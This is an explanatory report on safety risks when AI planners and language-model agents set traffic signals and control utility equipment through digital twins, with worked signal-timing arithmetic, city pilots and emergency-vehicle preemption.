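# Safety risks when AI planners control digital twins, traffic signals and utility grids in smart cities

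## How an AI proposal reaches a signal, switch or valve

In a smart city, operators use networked sensors and software to run services such as traffic control, electricity, water and drainage. For decades that software mostly followed rules that engineers had written. Cities and utilities are now adding AI planners, software that proposes changes to infrastructure settings or schedules. A planner might suggest a longer green light on a crowded road, a new switch position to relieve a power line, or a week for a crew to replace a water main. Many planners rely on a digital twin, a computer model that takes in data from the physical system and predicts what a change would do.

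A proposal can score well on the planner's own measure and still hurt somebody. For example, it may cut average delay at a junction while leaving an ambulance queued on the side street. Whether a proposal causes harm depends on what lies between the planner and the lamp, switch or valve, and most of that is much older than the AI.

### From sensor to switch

Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. Actuation is the step where the command changes the equipment. These loops repeat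 at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop can supply the target for another. An AI planner usually changes the targets at the top, while the older loops below work as before.

With a planner added, the chain still begins with sensors, such as wire loops under the road that detect vehicles, cameras, voltage meters and sewer level gauges. Sensors can stop almost nothing by themselves, but if one reports its own fault, all later stages can wait. The readings go into a data store, which in a utility's control centre is the data historian. It shares a network with the control server and the operators' screens. Software at this stage can reject readings that are impossible or too old, but a wrong reading that looks normal will get through.

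The digital twin uses the stored data to predict what a change would do. It can stop a proposal if the model covers its bad effects, such as a queue that would spill back through the next junction. The planner may try hundreds of candidate changes on the twin and can discard any that break a limit its designers wrote down, but neither check protects against something that nobody modelled.

The proposal must then pass an approval gate, a check outside the planner, before any equipment acts on it. The gate may be a control-room operator, a fixed rule or a second program. It is normally the last check that can reject a plan for being unwise, because the equipment itself rejects only commands that break a fixed limit.

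An approved command goes to a field controller in a roadside cabinet, substation or pumping station. NIST notes that protective relays and similar equipment mostly have local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. A traffic signal controller typically stores its own minimum green, amber and all-red times, and a command that would cut these short has no effect. The minimum green may be two seconds on a local road and fifteen on a main one.

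The physical equipment may also have an interlock, a device or rule separate from the planner that prevents a forbidden state whatever command arrives. A microwave oven, for example, stops when the door opens, even if there is time left on the timer. In a signal cabinet, the interlock is the conflict monitor. If crossing roads both get a green, it forces the junction into all-way flashing red. This is the junction's fail-safe state, the condition that equipment falls back to when it detects a fault. Similarly, a gas boiler shuts its gas valve when the flame goes out.

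Interlocks are the sturdiest part of the chain because they are simple, fast and independent of the planner's reasoning, but they also have the narrowest scope. A conflict monitor prevents crossing traffic from getting green lights at the same time, but it doesn't stop a legal signal plan that leaves a fire engine stuck behind forty cars. Fail-safe states are similarly limited because each protects against a particular danger. Opening a breaker protects the power line but cuts off everyone who depends on it, including patients on ventilators at home.

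### When a model counts as a twin

People use "digital twin" loosely. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) requires more than a simulation. The model must mimic a particular system, update dynamically with data from it, make predictions and inform decisions. Information must flow both ways between the physical system and the model, although a person may relay it from the model back to the system. The definition doesn't specify how often the model must update. A twin of a wind farm may update in real time, while a twin of an aircraft engine may update after each flight.

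That latitude matters in a city, where twins can range from planning models that staff update occasionally, perhaps after a yearly traffic count or when a new substation opens, to models with a live feed from detectors and meters. A planning model can help engineers decide where to put a bus lane, but it doesn't show the lorry that broke down in the lane ten minutes ago. A live model may show the lorry if the feed works, but a broken detector can spoil its prediction within seconds. When a city announces a twin, it is therefore useful to know how old the data are by the time the planner uses them.

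Either sort of digital twin can drift away from the system it models. The National Academies point out that sensors change, data sources come and go, and the physical system itself evolves, sometimes into conditions far from any that the original tests covered. Each change can require engineers to verify and validate the model again. The National Academies also want every prediction to carry a level of confidence. A planner needs this because a power line predicted to reach 96% of its limit would stay within the limit if the error is one percentage point, but could exceed it if the error is ten.

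When a language model does the planning, the digital twin may also relay its commands. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) places the twin between the agent and the machinery. The twin gives the agent a description of the current state and a set of functions it can call to control the machinery. An error in the twin can therefore distort both the information the agent plans from and the effect of its commands. Xia's prototypes are for factory automation, a far more orderly setting than a street, and even there the limitations include a dependence on precise digital representations and a continued need for people to step in when safety is at stake.

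### Optimisers, learned policies and language models

"Planner" can mean three quite different kinds of software. One is the numerical optimiser, for which an engineer writes down an objective, such as minimising total waiting time, and a list of constraints, such as minimum green times. An algorithm then searches for the settings that score best without breaking a constraint. In model predictive control, a common version, the software predicts what will happen over the next stretch of time, optimises over that period, applies the first step and repeats the process with fresh data. Because the constraints are written down, a reviewer can look for missing ones.

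A reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a reward that rises when, say, queues shrink. After training, it turns each new observation directly into an action. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, trace the spread of such policies through urban research from about 2015, mainly in traffic signals but also in tasks such as closing valves to isolate contaminated water. They fault these policies for depending on task-specific training environments, being hard to interpret and handling unexpected events poorly. Poor handling of unexpected events is a serious defect because these systems are needed most in emergencies such as floods.

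A language-model agent reads instructions, reports and measurements, calls tools such as a simulator, and writes a plan. It can use a typed notice about a burst water main, which a numerical planner would ignore unless someone had built an input for it. However, it is slower and less predictable than a numerical planner. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, observe that identical prompts can produce different outputs and that these models take seconds or minutes to respond, while inner control loops need responses within milliseconds. They favour using the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits, while a fast controller with proven stability runs the equipment.

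Let θ be the setting that the language model returns, θ* the ideal setting and δ the model's error, so that θ = θ* + δ. If the fast controller responds smoothly to changes in its settings, the error in its commands is at most L × |δ|, where L is a constant. A stable controller can absorb small disturbances, so a small δ does limited damage. Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem. The template needs a bound on how often δ is large, which the work they survey almost never supplies. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because a stable controller can hold a pump at a setting that floods a street.

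Researchers have applied all three kinds of planner to urban drainage. They have used predictive control and reinforcement learning for years, and *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) applies a language-model agent to the same task of limiting floods and sewer overflows. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes WaterAdmin, a community water system that combines different kinds of planner. A language model turns weather, human activity and staff instructions into operating targets, and an optimiser then controls the pumps and valves.

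### Who acts

The damage a bad proposal can do depends heavily on the planner's authority. A planner that advises shows a recommendation, and a person makes the change. A planner that needs approval sends the command itself once a person or program has approved it. A planner that acts alone needs no approval, so people find out about a change from the monitoring screen or by seeing its effects on the street. Published scales distinguish more levels of authority. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) rises from tool to consultant, collaborator and then expert, and the compendium warns of over-reliance even at the tool level. An operator who accepts every recommendation in effect lets an advisory planner act alone.

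SCOOT and SCATS, two rule-based systems, have adjusted signal timings to the traffic for decades without a person approving each change. By October 2010, SCATS licences covered 33,200 intersections in 144 cities. Engineers could accept this because the systems could make only a few kinds of change, and the field controllers' limits still applied. A language-model agent with access to several control systems can take many more kinds of action, and its designers cannot list in advance everything it might propose.

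*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that approving each step by hand does not scale. It recommends matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them as an agent demonstrates reliability. Reversibility is a sensible criterion because an operator can undo a poor signal timing a cycle or two later but cannot undo a flooded basement. Relaxing checks over time is harder to justify for infrastructure, because a planner builds its record on ordinary days, and even a long uneventful record is weak evidence of how it will behave in an ice storm.

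### Four routes to a hazard

The simplest way for an unsafe proposal to get through is for the objective to omit a safety requirement. A planner told to minimise average delay may hold a side street on red for longer, even if there is a fire station on it. Better simulation would not reveal the problem, because the digital twin would correctly predict that average delay falls. Someone has to notice the omission and add the requirement to the objective or to a gate outside the planner that checks its proposals.

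A plan can also be unsafe when the objective is fine but the model or its data are wrong. If the records show a switch as open when it is closed, the planner will produce a plan for the wrong network configuration. Han and colleagues describe how an attacker could cause an error deliberately, by adding subtle noise to traffic data near a hospital so that a routing system delays emergency vehicles. An approval gate that uses the same data will tend to miss the error.

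Two proposals that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, one crew may ask to take a power line out of service for repairs while another asks to take out its backup. Both requests pass because each check assumes that the rest of the network is intact. Planners built for a single task are prone to this error, and *TrafficClaw* (2026) finds that existing traffic-control methods are mostly built this way and cannot properly model how different parts of a traffic system affect one another. Failures can also spread from one utility to another. In an example from NIST, the loss of a microwave communications link takes a large generator offline, and the resulting blackout affects water treatment and fuel pipelines.

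Finally, a plan may be out of date by the time the equipment carries it out. A diversion worked out at 5.00 pm sends traffic into a street that a crash blocked at 5.04. Du and Chan explain that some of this delay is inherent in using language models, because the output is based on data from before the computation began, and that the controller keeps the previous setting if a call fails. That is a reasonable default while conditions are steady but a poor one in an emergency, when conditions change fastest and the computing service may be failing too. A gate that approved the plan at 5.00 therefore has to check it again when the equipment is about to act.

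### How far practice has gone

Rule-based adaptive signals and automatic control of power and water equipment are in daily use, but in July 2025 Han and colleagues described the field of urban language-model agents as being in its early stages. They classed the agents' role as "decision-supportive", which is closer to advising than to acting alone.

Fifteen months later, the research had spread to more kinds of equipment. The October 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues covers agents for traffic signals, freeways, buildings, water networks and power grids, including Grid-Agent, which tests its commands in a simulation first. Most of these studies stay within one urban system and rely on simulations, benchmark grids or offline data. Dong and colleagues see a "substantial gap" between this work and agents that can safely coordinate and control real urban systems across domains, on their own and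 over long periods. Du and Chan also criticize evaluations as "simulation-bound". *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), which tested models on 1,000 cases across six kinds of city task, reports a gap between understanding a situation and acting on it, as well as limited domain knowledge and misuse of tools.

Surveys count publications, so they miss a utility that runs an optimiser on its pumps without publishing the work. The gap that Dong and colleagues describe is more in coordination across systems than in control within one. To coordinate across systems, they propose a design with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent retrieves the state of the city from the digital twin, plans, and checks the plan against simulated results and constraints, starting over if a check fails. In the outer loop, the city carries out an approved decision, observes what happened and updates the twin. They offer this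 as a shared prototype and leave each domain to specify which actions the agent may take and whose authority it needs.

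## Language models setting traffic signals in Beijing and in simulation

In July 2026 Beijing announced that it had used a large AI model to control traffic signals for the first time. The pilot covers 13 junctions at Sidaokou in Haidian, a district in the north-west of the city. Cameras cover every junction, and the model adjusts the signal timings as traffic changes, according to *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), a report from the Beijing news site 京报网. The report says that journeys through the area clearly improved, but it gives no figure.

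### The Haidian pilot

A month earlier, the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) counted 19 junctions in the Haidian system, including the 13 at Sidaokou. It reported that average speed at Sidaokou rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The article doesn't define the index, give dates for the comparison or mention similar junctions without the AI. Traffic also varies with school terms, roadworks and weather, which may account for part of the gain.

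Cameras and other roadside sensors track the vehicles, and software combines the tracks into a live three-dimensional copy of each junction. The model analyses traffic flow, queue length and congestion, and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the system adds 1 to 15 seconds to the green light. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) identifies the company as ZKBRAIN and describes the signals as having "autonomous decision-making capabilities". Neither article mentions an officer approving each change, so the planner probably acts without human approval. The 15-second maximum limits the harm from any one bad decision if the roadside controllers enforce it.

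It is unclear how much of this work a language model does. The Chinese press uses "large model" (大模型) for both language models and other big neural networks, and the reports don't specify which kind this is. Comparing 200 timing plans is a numerical task that an ordinary optimiser could do.

None of these reports gives figures for collisions, near misses or pedestrian waiting times at the 13 junctions. *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026), from Beijing News Radio (北京新闻广播), reports zero deaths at 100 key junctions across the whole city in the first half of 2026. Its headline mentions this alongside AI-run signals, but the text doesn't attribute it to the AI. Even a confirmed zero at the 13 junctions would be weak evidence. If each of them averaged one death every 20 years, there would still be a 72% chance of no deaths at all 13 in any half-year.

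Beijing has accident data for some junctions. At Changchunjie, in another district, 京报网 reports 30% fewer accidents after engineers widened a cycle lane and improved the left-turn signals. Accident data may be missing for the AI junctions because of how officials specified the work. 中关村科学城管委会's *海淀区双智城市交通示范应用场景项目方案* (2025), a draft scheme from the local science-park authority that was apparently the origin of the pilot, offers up to 26 million yuan. The contractor gets half at the start and the rest after meeting the targets. The signal targets are to cover at least 25 junctions and generate at least 100 candidate plans per junction every 10 seconds. The scheme has no target for collisions, pedestrian delay or safe behaviour when a camera fails, so a contractor could be paid in full without measuring any of them.

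### Other cities and other degrees of control

In Beijing's Chaoyang district, five cooperating AI agents had taken over signals at 62 junctions by August 2026. According to the Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), one agent diagnoses congestion, another writes a timing plan and a third sends the plan to the signals. Delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15% on average. A favourable comment piece in the Beijing News, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), adds that the city needs a plan for people to take over when equipment or the network fails.

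In November the mapping company Amap started a more cautious system at nearly 100 junctions on minor roads. Amap's software proposes timings and the traffic authority applies them, roughly every 15 minutes outside the rush hour. *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (人民網日本語版, 2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, reports that vehicles' average stopped time fell by 19.4%.

Shanghai's police began testing their own model in March 2025 and had it at 360 junctions by the end of that year. According to their account of the training, reported by the journalist 杨 (2026), the model at first counted cars as congestion when they had stopped briefly to let pedestrians cross. The police assembled more than 6,000 examples of vehicles held up at junctions, and five rounds of training raised the accuracy of the model's alarms from 84.4% to 96.7%. A planner with the original fault could have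 tried to clear a queue of cars that were giving way to pedestrians.

Google's Green Light recommends new signal timings but does not control the signals directly. Before making recommendations, it uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how signals currently run, including their cycles, waiting times and coordination with neighbouring junctions. City engineers review the recommendations, adjust them if necessary and enter them through the city's existing system. Google later measures whether vehicles stop less often.

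Google's Green Light programme covered 18 cities in May 2025, when Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reported 114 intersections in Boston alone. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) puts the total at about 20 cities. Google says the programme could reduce vehicle stops by up to 30% and vehicle carbon dioxide emissions at intersections by up to 10%.

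Vancouver joined in July 2026 for a pilot that runs to the end of 2027. The city won't connect Google to its signals, so a fault or break-in at Google can't directly change a light in Vancouver. It also won't share its existing timing plans, so Google recommends changes without knowing the city's pedestrian crossing times, and the engineers have to check those themselves.

It is hard to judge from outside how carefully engineers check the recommendations. Google advertises that they can implement one in as little as five minutes, but that figure doesn't measure how long they spend studying it. In Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, a manager at Transport for Greater Manchester, which has 2,400 signals, praises the programme for finding opportunities "where we previously had no visibility". That is a benefit, but engineers who had no data on a junction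 also have little to test a recommendation against, which makes automation bias (accepting a machine's advice without enough checking) more likely.

### What a signal plan contains

A phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together, such as both directions of a main road. A cycle is one full run through the phases. The simplest junction has one phase for the main road and one for the side street. Much of the junction's safety depends on the short intervals between phases.

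The minimum green gives waiting drivers time to react and move off. Amber (yellow) must last long enough for a driver who is too close to stop. Engineers commonly calculate it as the reaction time plus v/(2a), where v is the approach speed and a is a comfortable rate of braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a one-second reaction time and braking of 3 metres per second squared, amber lasts 3.3 seconds. During the all-red interval, everyone waits while the last car leaves the junction. A 5-metre car crossing a 20-metre junction at the same speed needs 1.8 seconds, so changing from one phase to the other takes about 5 seconds.

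Pedestrians need far longer. They get a walk signal, commonly for about 7 seconds, then a clearance interval in which people already on the crossing can finish but nobody should start. Walking 14 metres at 1.2 metres a second takes 11.7 seconds, so a crossing of that length needs a clearance interval of about 12 seconds. People usually cross the main road while the side street has a green light, so the side street needs at least 19 seconds of green when somebody wants to cross, even if only three cars are waiting.

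To a planner that counts only vehicle delay, most of those 19 seconds are waste. Suppose that cars arrive at an even rate q, leave a queue at rate s once the light is green, and face a red of r seconds in a cycle of C seconds. The queue at the end of the red is qr cars, and it takes a further qr/(s − q) seconds to clear. Adding up everybody's waiting and dividing by the number of cars in a cycle gives an average delay of

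r² / (2C(1 − q/s)).

In a worked example, a junction has a 60-second signal cycle, and each main-road lane carries 600 cars an hour and discharges its queue at 1,800 an hour. The side street has 19 seconds of green and the two signal changes take 5 seconds each, so the main road has no green for 29 seconds and its average delay is 10.5 seconds. If the planner moves 7 seconds of green from the side street to the main road, leaving the side street with 12, the main road's average delay falls to about 6 seconds. With two lanes each way, the main road saves about 10,700 vehicle-seconds an hour, while a quiet side street with 150 cars an hour each way loses about 1,700. The net saving is two and a half vehicle-hours every hour, which gives the planner an excellent score.

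The change puts pedestrians at risk. Someone who steps off the kerb at the end of the walk signal used to have 17 seconds before the main road got a green (12 of clearance and 5 of amber and all-red), and now has 10. At 1.2 metres a second, they have walked 12 metres and are still in the last lane when the main road gets its green. An older person walking at 0.9 metres a second is still 5 metres from the far kerb, but would have finished crossing under the original timing. A simulation without pedestrians would predict the saving correctly but would not show this danger.

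Amap's illustration has the same gap. Traffic is split 80 to 20 between the two directions, so a 100-second cycle gives them 80 and 20 seconds of green, which 人民網日本語版 describes as the most efficient division. Twenty seconds would be just enough for the 14-metre crossing, but a 28-metre road would need about 30. The example is simplified for newspaper readers and omits even the amber interval. The traffic authority presumably applies its own minimum green times, but vehicle counts alone give no reason to keep them.

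Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, discusses a planned trial at one junction near Brisbane and asks whose time such a system should favour outside a school at 8.30 am, when drivers, a bus full of children and pupils on foot are all waiting. A city can give each group's waiting time a weight in the planner's objective. The time pedestrians get to cross shouldn't be traded off in this way, because the planner could then cut it too short when traffic is heavy. It should be a fixed limit in the roadside controller that the planner cannot change.

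### The conflict monitor

If the controller fails, the conflict monitor takes over. This unit sits in the same cabinet and measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it responds to what the signals are showing, regardless of what the controller was supposed to do. A technician sets its table of permitted signal combinations for that junction, often with physical links on a removable card.

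For the simple junction above, the table has four entries: main-road traffic, side-street traffic, the walk signal across the main road and the walk signal across the side street. These form six pairs. The technician permits main-road traffic together with the walk signal across the side street, and side-street traffic together with the walk signal across the main road, and forbids the other four pairs. A monitor with 16 channels compares 120 pairs many times a second.

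The monitor trips when a forbidden pair stays lit for longer than a set limit, typically less than half a second. Relays then disconnect the lamps from the controller and connect them to a separate flasher, which puts the junction into flashing red. The junction normally stays that way until a technician finds the fault and resets the monitor. Many monitors also trip if a signal head goes completely dark or an amber is too short.

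The monitor would not react to the shortened crossing, however, because no forbidden pair of signals is ever lit together and its table has no channel for a pedestrian still in the last lane. The main road gets its green only after the walk signal ends and the side street turns amber and then red.

It also can't detect a plan that gives a side street too little green time. Suppose the planner gives the street 7 seconds of green in a 120-second cycle. If the queue takes 2 seconds to start moving and each car then takes 2 seconds to pass, two or three cars get through per cycle. If 150 cars arrive in an hour, five join the queue in each cycle, and after an hour about 75 are waiting in a line half a kilometre long. The line may run back through another junction and block a bus route or an ambulance. Preemption, which interrupts the normal timing for an emergency vehicle, can turn the light green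 but can't remove the cars in front.

The same limit applies to deliberate attacks. Mirjalili cites US researchers who tested attacks on a network of 100 traffic lights and showed that an intruder could freeze lights or change their timing. A working conflict monitor should stop an intruder from giving crossing roads a green light at the same time, but it won't stop the intruder from holding a legal green for ten minutes.

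### A language model behind a safety filter

Some of these harms need a check of the whole plan. In April 2026, Jiazhao Shi of New York University proposed one for a language-model controller in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*. In Shi's simulation of a four-way junction, a conventional program makes the first suggestion. An LSTM, a type of neural network suited to sequences, uses the past 120 seconds of traffic to predict the next 60. The program then scores each signal phase by its predicted queues, waiting time and lane occupancy, and suggests the one with the highest score.

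The language model runs only when queues or waits are rising quickly, or when the two best phases have similar scores. It receives the present and predicted traffic, the suggested phase and the timing limits, and returns a recommendation in a fixed format with a duration and an explanation. A separate safety filter checks the recommendation against a minimum green of 10 seconds, a maximum of 45 and an amber of 3, as well as rules for waiting pedestrians and emergency vehicles. If the recommended green is too long, the filter shortens it to the maximum. It can also discard the recommendation and use the program's original suggestion.

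Shi compares this design with fixed timings, with a rule that extends the green while a queue remains, and with the LSTM program alone, under balanced flow, a directional peak and a sudden surge. All the results are placeholders. Shi introduces them as "illustrative" and says that real simulator output should replace them in the final version, although the abstract and summary present them as findings. The paper therefore provides no evidence on how much delay a language model saves or how often its unfiltered advice breaks a limit. For the surge, the placeholder average waits are 82.7 seconds with fixed timings, 70.4 with the rule, 61.8 with the LSTM program and 52.9 with the language model added. Without the safety filter, the placeholder wait is 50.7 seconds and 4.8% of decisions break a limit.

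The paper's zero violations after filtering would mean little even with real data, because a filter that forces every command inside a set of limits always prevents violations of those limits. Safety depends on whether the limits are right. A 10-second minimum green is far below the 19 seconds needed for the 14-metre crossing, so the pedestrian rule has to provide the remaining time. Shi leaves the set of safe actions largely undefined, apart from blocking phase changes that would skip a waiting pedestrian. That rule depends on a yes-or-no field that records whether anyone has asked to cross. If the push button is broken, the field reads "false" and the filter does not apply the rule. The listed limits also do not include an all-red interval.

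The evidence is firmer on what happens when a planner trained in a simulator must follow a real controller's rules, although it comes from reinforcement learning rather than language models. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal policies in one simulator and ran them in a second, altered one that stood in for the street. Simulators let a policy jump from any phase to any other, whereas real controllers enforce minimum green times, clearance times and often a fixed phase order. On networks built from the signal plans of two Arizona cities, some versions of these rules prohibited about 43% of the jumps. When a policy requested a prohibited jump, the simulated controller ignored the request and held the current phase.

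These rules caused some of the smallest losses in performance of anything that Al Rafi and colleagues tested, which weakens the argument that hard limits would spoil an AI planner's results. Delays between a command and its effect caused the largest losses. The policies made a decision every 10 seconds, and the delays ranged from 20 to 60 seconds. Haidian's system takes 50 seconds to generate 200 plans, which is within that range, so its plans may suffer in a similar way if it works from a snapshot taken at the start. Methods that predicted the traffic at the moment the command would take effect recovered most of the loss. The benchmark covers only vehicles, so it can't show whether any of these policies would give pedestrians enough time to cross the road.

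## Keeping routes open for ambulances and fire engines

Cities have long used preemption, which interrupts a traffic signal's normal timing to give ambulances and fire engines a green light. The controller in the roadside cabinet carries it out, whether an engineer or an AI planner chose the normal timing. An AI planner's timings still affect how many cars are in the way when the ambulance arrives.

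### From request to recovery

The junction first has to detect the emergency vehicle. Older systems use a flashing light or infrared emitter on the vehicle and a receiver at the signal, so a bend or a large lorry can block the request. Others use microphones to pick up the siren, but an echo from a building can turn the wrong light green. Newer systems send the vehicle's GPS position by radio or mobile network. Roswell, Georgia, is fitting preemption at all 107 of its signals. WSB-TV reports that the system starts clearing the way before the vehicle arrives, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell enhances emergency response with cutting-edge traffic signal technology* adds that it can detect a turning vehicle and adjust the light.

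The controller can't switch straight to green, because people may still be in the junction. It has to end the current phase with the usual clearance intervals. On the 14-metre crossing from the earlier example, a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb needs 12 seconds, and amber and all-red take another 5. An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers about 236 metres in those 17 seconds, so the controller has to receive the request while the ambulance is at least that far away. A city can let the controller cut the pedestrian interval short in an emergency, but this endangers anyone still on the crossing.

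The waiting cars also have to clear the junction. At 2 seconds to start and 2 more per car, as before, ten cars in a lane need 22 seconds. Adding the 17 seconds for ending the other phase makes 39 seconds, during which the ambulance would cover about 540 metres. In a city centre, it may still be several junctions away when the signals have to start changing.

Once the emergency vehicle has passed, the junction's signals have to return to coordination with those at neighbouring junctions. Coordinated signals start their greens at set intervals, so that a group of cars leaving one junction reaches the next on green. Suppose preemption puts a junction 25 seconds behind on a 60-second cycle. If the controller can trim 9 seconds from each cycle without making any green shorter than its minimum, it needs three cycles to catch up. In Winnipeg's pilot, which covered 17 junctions and equipped both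 ambulances and fire engines, signals returned to normal after two cycles, according to the City of Winnipeg's *Winnipeg Fire Paramedic Service launches emergency vehicle pre-emption pilot* (2024).

The signal controller should ignore an AI planner's commands while giving an emergency vehicle priority. Otherwise, a plan calculated before the request could switch the signal back to the old phase while the ambulance is still approaching. The controller also needs a time limit, because a fire engine that parks with its emitter on could keep the light green indefinitely.

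### Conflicting requests and blocked roads

Two emergency vehicles may request green lights that conflict. A simple controller serves whichever request came first, or ranks vehicles by class. Some optical emitters flash 14 times a second for high priority and 10 for low, so the controller can put a fire engine ahead of a bus.

It is sometimes better to serve the later ambulance first. Suppose one ambulance will arrive from the west in 15 seconds, on a clear road, and another from the north in 20 seconds, behind six waiting cars. The controller needs 5 seconds to change phase and holds each green for 2 seconds after an ambulance arrives. If it serves the western ambulance first, the northern road gets its green at 22 seconds, the cars take 14 seconds to clear, and the northern ambulance is 16 seconds late. If it serves the northern road first, the western ambulance is only 12 seconds late.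 A planner could find the better order, but the dispatcher would have to tell it which patient is in greater danger.

When two emergency vehicles request a green from different directions, the crew that doesn't get it has to know. Many junctions have a beacon that shows drivers which direction has the preempted green, and some vehicles have a display in the cab. Other road users can also miss the change. In Hillsboro, Oregon, in January 2005, a light-rail train reportedly hit a fire engine crossing on a preempted green, because the train's operator was looking at signals further down the line.

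A green light also does not help an ambulance if the next signal is red and the block between them is full, because the cars in front have nowhere to go. At about 7 metres per car, a 100-metre block holds 14 cars in each lane. The far junction has to turn green first, which a receiver at the near junction cannot arrange. A planner with the ambulance's route and a live digital twin could clear the junctions in the right order, and this is probably the best argument for using one.

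A planner can also create the queue. In the earlier example, the side street that got only 7 seconds of green had 75 cars waiting after an hour, and they would need about two and a half minutes of continuous green to clear. Drivers often pull aside and ambulances can use the opposite lane, but a narrow street with parked cars may leave no room for either. Changing the signals also can't move a stalled robotaxi or reopen a street that a repair crew has closed.

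### A weight or a limit

Suppose a new signal plan saves 4 seconds for each of 3,000 vehicles an hour, a total of 12,000 vehicle-seconds, but delays one ambulance by 90 seconds. An optimiser that minimises total weighted delay multiplies the ambulance's delay by some weight w. The plan then changes the total by

90w − 12,000.

The optimiser accepts the plan if the result is negative, which happens whenever w is below about 133. With a weight of 1, the ambulance counts as one more car. Even with a weight of 100, the optimiser still accepts the plan.

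The threshold weight also rises with traffic. If N vehicles each save s seconds and the ambulance loses d seconds, the threshold is Ns/d. For a saving of 4 seconds and a delay of 90, it is about 13 with 300 vehicles an hour at night and 267 with 6,000. If an engineer set the weight at 150, the optimiser would reject the plan at 3,000 vehicles an hour but accept it at 3,400. A fixed weight therefore gives ambulances the least protection on busy roads, where they are most likely to get stuck.

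With a hard constraint, the optimiser considers only plans that delay no ambulance by more than, say, 10 seconds, and picks the one that delays other traffic least. This rules out the 90-second plan, however much time it would save everyone else. Sometimes no plan will meet the limit, for example when two ambulances need conflicting green lights, so the optimiser needs a backup rule, such as choosing the plan with the shortest ambulance delay. A constraint also treats a 1-second delay the same as a 9-second one. A sensible design would therefore use a limit to rule out long delays and a weight to reduce short ones.

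Neither method helps if the ambulance is missing from the calculation. A planner may choose its signal timings at 5.00 pm, before an emergency call comes in at 5.10. Engineers can deal with this by testing each plan with an imaginary ambulance on every approach, or by limiting queues on the roads around hospitals and fire stations.

### An average over six ambulances

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes REG-TSC, a system in which a language model at each junction chooses the next signal phase. When an emergency vehicle is at the junction or will pass through it, the model reasons for longer and retrieves guidance that another model distilled from past emergencies. In simulations of road networks in Jinan, Hangzhou and Beijing's Yizhuang district, with 17 to 177 junctions, REG-TSC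 reduced emergency vehicles' waiting time by an average of 83.16%.

That figure compares REG-TSC with the mean of ten rival controllers, several of which did extremely badly. Under one rival, emergency vehicles waited an average of 1,338 seconds in an 1,800-second Hangzhou simulation. Compared with the best rival in each of the six scenarios, REG-TSC cut emergency vehicles' waiting times by about 34% on average. It did worse than the best rival in two scenarios. Its emergency vehicles waited 130 seconds in the busier Hangzhou scenario, compared with 111 for GPT-4o Mini using the same emergency reasoning, and 127 seconds in the quieter Yizhuang scenario, compared with 118 for an older reinforcement-learning method.

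The averages are also a poor guide to the worst case, since each run had only six emergency vehicles. An average wait of 130 seconds could mean that all six waited about two minutes, or that five had no wait and the sixth waited 13 minutes. Li and colleagues ran a further test with 20 emergency vehicles and found little spread in their travel times. This is reassuring, but if one trip in a hundred goes badly wrong, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including no such trip.

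The training objective gives another reason to worry about rare long waits. REG-TSC treats emergency priority as an instruction in the prompt and a term in the reward, with no hard limit on delay. If Q and Q′ are the queue lengths before and after a phase, and W is the emergency vehicle's wait in seconds during it, the reward is

5(Q − Q′)/Q′ + (5 − W)/(W + 1).

The second term falls quickly at first but never goes below −1. When the wait rises from 30 to 60 seconds, the reward drops by only about 0.1, and the model can offset that by shortening a queue from 51 cars to 50. A vehicle that waits through several phases incurs a penalty in each, but within one phase the reward is almost the same for a long wait as for a very long one.

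In one sample prompt, an ambulance is 276.8 metres from the stop line and will reach it in 15.9 seconds, with five cars queuing in its lane. By the rule used above, those cars need 12 seconds to clear, so the light has to turn green within about 4 seconds. Li and colleagues report that the model takes 4.07 seconds on average to produce a decision, which would use up that time even before any amber or all-red phase. In the prompt, emergency vehicles also have to keep their place in the queue, which may exaggerate the delay because real drivers often move aside.

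### Ambulances and slow walkers

A planner that helps ambulances can still fail other people who need special treatment. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) tested cases involving ambulance priority and elderly pedestrians at one simulated junction. A conventional controller runs the signals, and a language model adjusts its settings when something unusual happens. They used two controllers, one based on model predictive control and the other on max-pressure. The max-pressure controller multiplies the queue imbalance on each movement by a weight, adds up the results for each phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest total. The language model can raise the weight for an ambulance's lane or set the weight for a blocked lane to zero.

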